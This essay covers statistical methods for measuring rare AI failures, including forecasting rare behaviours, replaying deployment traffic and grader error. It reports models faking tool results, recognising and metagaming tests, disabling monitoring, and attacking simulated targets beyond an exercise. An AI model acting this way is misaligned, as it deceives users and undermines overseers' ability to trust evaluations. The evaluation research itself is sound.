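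Those estimates also have errors. If people check 1,000 good answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged 5, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. The corrected failure rate would then range from about 0.4% to below zero, which is too wide to be useful. For failures this rare, the shop would do better to have people check all 600 or so flagged answers. That removes the false alarms, so the only remaining error comes from the few bad answers the grader missed.

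The correction works better when failures are common or the grader is very good at telling good answers from bad. If a grader flags 60% of bad answers and 40% of good ones, the correction divides by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which makes any error in the reported rate five times larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases.

The grader's error rates must also be the same on the labelled answers as on the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a grader to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the grader recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study had to assume that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs. The shop would make a riskier assumption if it reused a grader's old error rates for a new model,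 since the new model's mistakes might be harder to spot.

Another method uses labels for the new model's own answers. Suppose people check a random 200 of its 5,000 answers and find that 6% are bad. The grader rejects 7.5% of those 200 and 7.3% of all 5,000, so the 200 were probably slightly worse than average. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the 0.2-point difference from the 6%, giving 5.8%. A refined version, PPI++, scales this adjustment to reduce the variance of the estimate.

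Faulty expected answers cause similar problems. The airline benchmark had 50 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The models' success rates were significantly higher on the remaining 26.

### What an error bar includes

Error bars can make a score look reliable even when the questions were badly chosen. Suppose an employee writes 500 short, clear questions and the model gets 90% right, but real customers write long, confusing messages and get good answers only 80% of the time. The shop would report 90% plus or minus 2.6 points. If the employee wrote 50,000 questions of the same kind, the margin would shrink to 0.26 points, but the score would still be 10 points too high.

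| Source of error | Included in the error bar? |
|---|---|
| Which questions the shop happened to draw | Yes, for the distribution it drew them from |
| Random differences between answers | Yes |
| Questions that share a source | Only with a clustered formula |
| A grader that is too strict or too lenient | Only if the shop corrects for it and allows for uncertainty in the correction |
| Questions unlike those that customers ask | No |
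| Questions the model saw in training | No |
| Changes in the model or its customers after the test | No |

The objection is right that error bars don't account for the employee's questions being unrepresentative, but error bars are still useful. Leaving them out wouldn't make the questions any more representative, and the shop might then reject a new version for scoring 87% on one set of 500 questions when the old one had scored 90% on another, a difference that could be due to chance.

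## Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its model reveals one customer's address to another. It draws 1,000 conversations at random from its traffic, and people check all the answers and find no leaks. The estimated failure rate and its standard error are both zero. But a model that leaks an address once in 2,000 conversations has a 61% chance of producing no leaks in a sample of this size.

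### What a clean result establishes

If the model fails with probability p, and the conversations are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, the shop looks for the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

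p ≈ 3/n

For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n, because ln(0.01) ≈ −4.6. After 1,000 clean conversations, the shop can put the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, or below 0.46% with 99% confidence. These limits are confidence bounds, so the method that produces them has a 5% or 1% chance of error. One leak among the 1,000 conversations would raise the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.47%.

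Much lower failure rates still matter to a large service. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of every 100,000. That is about 100 times a day, but a test of ordinary size will probably miss it:

| Test conversations | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

Measuring the rate of a failure takes far more conversations than seeing it once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million samples, because that precision requires about 100 failures. This chatbot takes a day to handle that many conversations.

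Grading is also a problem at this size. In 300,000 conversations, even a fairly accurate grader's false alarms would probably far outnumber the three or so real failures.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies the same arithmetic to software that already has a record of use. It defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. An annex, which offers guidance rather than requirements, lists how much failure-free use would support each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table, which includes these figures:

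| Level | Allowed failures per demand | Failure-free demands (95%) | Failure-free demands (99%) | Failure-free hours in continuous use (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion |

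A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as a reactor overheating. Each entry is 3 or 4.6 divided by the lowest failure rate in the level's range. The hours come from separate hourly limits, which go down to one dangerous failure in a billion hours for level 4. One copy of the software would take about 340,000 years to run for three billion hours.

The figures hold only if the software doesn't change, the operational profile stays the same and somebody notices every failure. If a failure occurs, the team has to fix it and start counting again. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in that time and has each defect fixed. Neither has a known defect at the end, but only the first program's record is good evidence that it will run for another 10,000 hours without failing.

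They also object to adding up hours from many copies, since running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show that any copy can run for two hours. The objection matters less for the shop, where each conversation starts afresh.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through an aviation-style target, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is:

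10 hours / −ln(1 − 10^−9) ≈ 10^10 hours

One copy would take 1,141,550 years to accumulate that much test time. Ten thousand copies would still take 114 years, and the testers should expect to see about one failure in that time, too few for a precise estimate.

Testers normally fix bugs as they find them, and they can try to extrapolate from the improvement with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failure rate after each fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted curve it fell by a factor of about four with each fix.

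The target failure rate is much lower. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the target it can fail on no more than about 3 in 10^15 of them. On the fitted curve, this program would reach that rate after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug is rarer than the one before and takes longer to find. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 10^14 tests, or 340,000 years at ten tests a second. For the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curve continues to hold.

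Systems that rarely receive an input are an exception to this calculation. Butler and Finelli give an expected test time of 16 days for a program that gets one input a month, if testers can run ten inputs a second. Testers can also run thousands of conversations with a language model at once, which saves years, but they still have to pay to run and grade each one.

Adding a second safeguard is another possible shortcut. If the shop's model leaks an address once in 1,000 conversations and a filter misses one leak in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. That is right only if the filter does as well on the model's actual leaks as it did in its own test. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent when failure rates are very low. Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs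 failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the same data, however, found that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times better than a single version. So the shop should add the filter, but it shouldn't claim a rate of one in a million without testing the two together.

### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With R as the probability of getting through a mile without a death, and C as the confidence level:

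n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars, driven day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate this level of safety by test-driving before release.

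At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the total should have passed 275 million in early July.

Reaching that number doesn't show that the cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Its total mileage also combines many software releases, and most of the driving came after the cars had started carrying passengers.

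More common outcomes are easier to judge. Based on Waymo's published figures, its cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence of a safety benefit. The evidence is weaker for deaths alone, though it would be surprising if a fleet with so few serious crashes had more fatal ones than human drivers.

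### Forecasting from near misses

A single pass-or-fail trial usually can't distinguish a question that the model answers badly 1% of the time from one that it never answers badly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce a failure, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast failures across a much larger number of queries.

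The method starts with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. For the shop, this would be the chance that the model leaks an address in reply to a particular message. The tester can estimate it by running the query many times. If the unwanted output is a specific sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's tokens, which takes much less computation.

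The next step is to rank the queries by elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest value is roughly Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is roughly Q(100). Evaluating a release that will receive 100,000 queries requires Q(100,000), which is outside the range of the test.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

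ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit. A straight line can therefore continue as far as necessary without ever giving a probability above 100%. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that for the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = a × ψ + b

Here is how this might look for the shop. The first two rows come from its 1,000 test queries, and the last two extend the line:

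| Share of queries above this level | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | −1.53 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% | −0.14 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.69 to the score. This halves the exponent when the probability is written as a power of ten, so the probability goes from 10^−4 to 10^−2 to 10^−1 to 10^−0.5. If the shop had run each of the 1,000 queries once, it would probably have seen no leaks, but it can forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a leak about a third of the time. The actual method fits the line to the ten highest scores rather than to two points.

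The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, with location μ and scale β, for which the probability of exceeding x is:

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

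For large x, the inner exponential ε is tiny, so 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. This leaves S(x) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β. It doesn't follow from the theory that a language model's scores must be of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues support that choice with an analogy to the way training reduces a model's errors, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

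The researchers tested the method on requests for hazardous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, and the researchers measured elicitation probabilities in two Claude models and the base models behind them. They then used small subsets of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger subsets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

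Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of the Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have missed badly. The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many harmless queries determine its forecast for the few dangerous ones. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer might release a model because of one.

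A forecast of Q(n) also helps to estimate the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. With 100,000 queries that each have a 0.001% chance of producing a failure, it is 63%. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

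Most of these results concern the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, but a model can reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were correct three-quarters of the time about whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

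The method forecasts the effect of receiving more queries, assuming they come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's replies. The experiments could check the forecasts only because even the largest deployments were small enough to test directly, and nobody has checked a forecast for billions of queries this way.

### When the rare queries are a different kind

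Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' chatbot messages that had been labelled "toxic". The unwanted behaviour was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

They trace the errors to three causes. One is noise, because the line depends on a handful of top scores. With ten scores, the noise tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why the original forecasts erred in that direction. Another is curvature, since the true tail may bend above or below the line. The third is a rare kind of query that happens to be missing from the test.

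In a constructed example of the third problem, a model has a secret password and instructions never to reveal it, and about 0.3% of prompts are much better than the others at extracting it. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and can't show how the model handles the others, however it is drawn.

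This may explain why the method did better in the original experiments, where one language model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instruction. Those queries were probably more alike than messages from thousands of people, and the shop's traffic is more like the latter. The shop should treat a worrying forecast as a reason to act, but a reassuring one as weak evidence.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst failures in the deployment set from the test set, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error. In one trial without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. After they blocked changes that would make the model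 riskier, the squared forecast error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60 and the leaks became far less likely.

On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the training would work on the leading models. A developer would also need to train on the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures, which is difficult if nobody has found them yet.

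### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling takes the idea behind the stratified sample further. Testers choose more of the inputs that they expect to fail, then weight each failure to correct for this. Suppose 1% of the shop's questions mention gift cards, and the shop suspects that these cause most of the leaks. It could make them half of its test set. Gift-card questions would then be 50 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so each leak on one of them should count as 1/50 of a leak. In general, if P(x) is the probability of an input in real use and Q(x) is its probability in the test, then:

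estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ P(x)/Q(x), summed over the inputs that failed

The estimate is right on average as long as every input that might fail has some chance of being included in the test. If the suspicion about which inputs are likely to fail is accurate, the estimate is also far more precise than one from an ordinary sample of the same size.

Kim and colleagues used an algorithm to find the inputs to concentrate on. They took school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers in each to create about 100,000 versions. The failures clustered. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The algorithm starts with random versions, then shifts the sampling towards versions similar to those the model got wrong. In the best case, this cut the number of model runs needed by a factor of 156. The method also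 distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one problem, one model failed 0.025% of the time and another 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss.

The method works well here because each problem has a short list of parts that can vary, and the algorithm can learn which values cause trouble. Customers' messages have no such list. The algorithm also can't start learning until it has found at least one failure, and if it concentrates on gift cards too early, it may miss a different cause of leaks. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by always mixing in some ordinary samples.

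Reweighting can also reduce the computation needed to estimate elicitation probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing why one answer per query isn't enough. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once at temperature zero, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times with ordinary randomness.

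Running every query 10,000 times is expensive, so researchers sampled answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. If the altered version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/100 of a failure. The resulting estimates matched those from repeatedly sampling the original model, but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which a shop that rents its model from a developer wouldn't have.

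Angell and colleagues then used extreme value theory to forecast the worst case among new queries, and the forecasts were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, however. They had reworded each of 309 requests 25 times and split the versions at random between a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every request in the deployment set also appeared in the test set in different words. Rewording alone sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

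Another approach estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer of more than 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces more than 3,000, and one in ten of those produces more than 10,000. Multiplying the three fractions gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 for an answer of more than 10,000 words, though the tester never had to estimate a probability lower than 1 in 10. At each step, the tester makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest answers and keeps the new prompts whose answers still exceed the current threshold.

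Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to study excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 runs and no access to the models' parameters. The calculation requires a distribution with known probabilities, so their prompts were sequences of tokens that a program generated from random numbers. They say the results are suitable for comparing models under controlled conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. To estimate this for its own customers, the shop would have to start from their messages and find a way to vary them that kept each kind as common as it is in real traffic.

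## Whether a sample of past use predicts behaviour after release

Before the shop releases a new version of its model, it can run that version on a random sample of last month's customer messages, grade the replies and use the failure rate as a forecast for next month. Because the sample comes from past traffic, the shop won't know how good the forecast was until customers have used the new version for a while. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has tested such forecasts by making them for its own models and comparing them with what happened after release.

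### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
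3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer asked the shop's old model about returning a lamp, got a reply asking when it had arrived, and answered "the 3rd, i think". The new model would receive all three messages and write the fourth. The method tests one reply at a time, in a conversation where the old model wrote the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

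The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered the "Thinking" releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They used GPT-5 as a grader to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

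The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which came too late to inform the release.

### How good the forecasts were

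Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The gap was smaller over all 27 cases, where the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 cases with large changes involve GPT-5.4, so most of that evidence is retrospective.

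Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with one release. The simulation missed only one of the 13 cases. It predicted that the rate of sexual content would fall by a third in GPT-5.2, but the rate rose by two-thirds.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The errors for GPT-5.4 varied widely, as these examples show (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

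| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but after release it was 21 times as common as predicted. The same graders produced both the predicted and actual rates, so a mistake they made equally often in both wouldn't show up in any of these comparisons.

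A much cheaper forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast p against the K bad replies that the grader found among N real ones:

loss = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate K/N. The simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. It had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher.

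That result depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts. The loss gives more weight to common behaviours, and without this category the simulation would have come out ahead. The team had at first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this error moved the simulation from slightly ahead to slightly behind. The simulation did beat estimates based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't count this as confirmation because it had corrected errors in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before the release also did better than the estimates based on the difficult prompts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

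OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the other 9. Comparing them over all 20 categories is fairer, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed. However, large changes matter most for a release decision, and a no-change forecast can never predict one, whereas the simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple.

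The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. But that is only one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how well the search finds others. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the search found nothing new. The researchers assumed that it would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. If that is right, it should have found any behaviour more common than 20 in 700,000, or about 3 in 100,000, because a behaviour with an expected count of 20 has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were as many as ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

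### Unfaithful simulations and changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The inputs are then the right ones, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the simulation. If A is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, B is its simulated rate on its own conversations, and R is its real rate, then:

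A / R = (A / B) × (B / R)

A/B is the error from changed inputs, and B/R is the error from an unfaithful simulation. These errors can cancel out. For example, if using old conversations halves the estimated rate and the simulation doubles it, the forecast will look correct.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulation accounted for at least a factor of eight (21 / 2.5) and changed inputs for the rest. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and say they have since fixed this.

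Conversations with GPT-5.2 were a fairly good substitute for conversations with GPT-5.4, a model released a few months later in much the same product. Even so, inputs seem to change all the time. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, so users didn't cause all the variation. The researchers had sampled from a long stretch of past conversations and now think the most recent ones might have worked better. A shop with seasonal trade has a harder choice, because next January's messages may be more like last January's than like December's.

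Later releases have added less evidence than they could have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, said the method was experimental and its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that by July OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. The changes seem to have helped. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour.

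OpenAI now replays the same conversations with the old and new models and compares the two simulated rates. If the simulation halves both rates, their ratio is still right. The shop could do the same, but the comparison doesn't remove errors that affect only one model.

### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI's staff ran this study on private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat its central comparison, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and users who received free access and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models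 would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

The forecasts were better than one might expect from such old data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and that 3% consisted of a single greeting. The forecasts were much worse for behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, which WildChat hardly includes. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader made the average forecast only slightly worse.

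### Models that recognise a test

The refund calculator returns the same refund whether a tester or a customer enters the price. A language model may behave differently if something in the conversation suggests a test. Suppose the shop's model gives bad answers to 6% of questions in general but to only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the test conversations, the evaluation will report:

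0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%

A larger sample wouldn't correct this.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. "Metagaming" is their word for reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model. Williams and colleagues looked for it in GPT-5.2's written reasoning. They also had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and decide whether it came from a test:

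| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people casually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

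A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise reason about being tested. The mathematics problems were almost always recognisable as tests, but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about grading while solving them. Competition problems also have right answers, which a model has as much reason to give outside a test as in one. Recognition is more worrying in the tests for scheming, because they are meant to reveal how a model behaves without apparent oversight.

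A model can become more likely to recognise tests during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which the share of answers showing awareness of a test rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

Newer models may also be more likely to recognise simulated use as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Astra took 53% fewer seriously objectionable actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, than Sol did. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. This makes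 it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it had noticed the test, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Outside evaluators had more trouble. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

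Recognising that it is being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked targets on a simulated internet. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know whether it would have attacked targets it believed were real.

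### What past use cannot contain

If the shop starts letting customers send photographs of damaged goods, its old conversations won't include any, so replaying those conversations cannot show how often the model fails on photographs. The shop has to write or collect new test cases and guess how common each kind will be.

Customers also adapt to a model. People who know that the old one can't handle a complicated complaint will phone instead, so its conversations don't include their complaints. If the new model is better, they may start writing to it, and it will receive harder questions than the ones it was tested on. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can cope with a sudden change in what models can do. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will inevitably appear only after release,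 which is a reason to keep looking for them then.

Agent tasks are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. A programming agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, changing them and sending requests to other computers. By the time somebody replays the task, those files and computers have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

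OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks from its own staff. The simulating model could look at the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A further model then compared the real and simulated runs and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. If the runs were indistinguishable, the expected rate would be 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the rate was around 42%.

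A simulated tool response can be convincing and still be wrong, so checking whether the forecasts come true is a better test. The simulation predicted more seriously objectionable actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison at one company. The original conversation is also less useful to the simulating model when the new agent takes a very different route. If the old agent gave up after ten minutes and the new one works for five hours, there are no original tool responses for most of that time.

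## Why shipping when every test passes fails for learned systems

After explaining evaluations to clients, Hughes has more than once heard them conclude that these are unit tests for AI models. Hughes finds the comparison useful but thinks it leads people to assume that green means safe. A team that has released software under the all-pass rule for years may want the same rule for its model. The argument for the rule has five premises:

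1. The suite contains the failures that matter.
2. A test gives the same verdict each time.
3. A change affects a limited, known part of the system.
4. Every failure is a defect that somebody can fix without disturbing anything else.
5. Nobody optimised the system to pass these particular tests.

If the test suite covers the failures that matter and gives stable results, passing every test shows that those failures are absent. If nobody tuned the system to the tests, the passes are also evidence that it handles similar inputs correctly. And if changes have limited effects and programmers can fix failures one at a time, a team can get every test to pass in a reasonable time. Ordinary software doesn't strictly meet these conditions, but it often comes close enough for the rule to be useful.

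### Whether the suite contains the failures that matter

The refund calculator's test suite missed the half-cent refund, so the premise can fail even for a few lines of code. But a programmer can list most of the likely mistakes in that code by reading each condition. A language model can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed, even while it improves on everything its developers measure.

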